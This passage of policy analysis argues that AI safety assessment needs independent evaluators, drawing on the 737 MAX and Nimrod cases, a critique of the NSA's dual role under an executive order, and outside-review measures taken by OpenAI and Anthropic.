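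Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on a manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX. Boeing played down a new flight-control system, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The employees who worked on the approval knew far more about the technology than most outsiders, but some later said managers had pressured them to approve designs quickly.

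Outside assessors can also fail, especially if they depend on the people they check. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and the inquiry criticised the company for approving the work without examining it properly. An AI testing firm that needs a developer's permission to see its next model has a similar reason to avoid antagonising that developer.

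The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism of Executive Order 14409. The NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and judges whether a model meets it, and because the tests are secret, outside experts cannot catch the agency's errors. The article proposes giving the assessment to research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers whose models they would test. Officials would still make the final decision. Using these centres would add time and cost, and they would still depend on the government as their only customer, but they would have no stake in whether a product sells.

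Developers themselves have taken some steps towards outside review. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen public institutions that can test models before release. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer, which makes it harder for managers to pick a sympathetic reviewer. However, the trust has to approve the report itself only when Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead.
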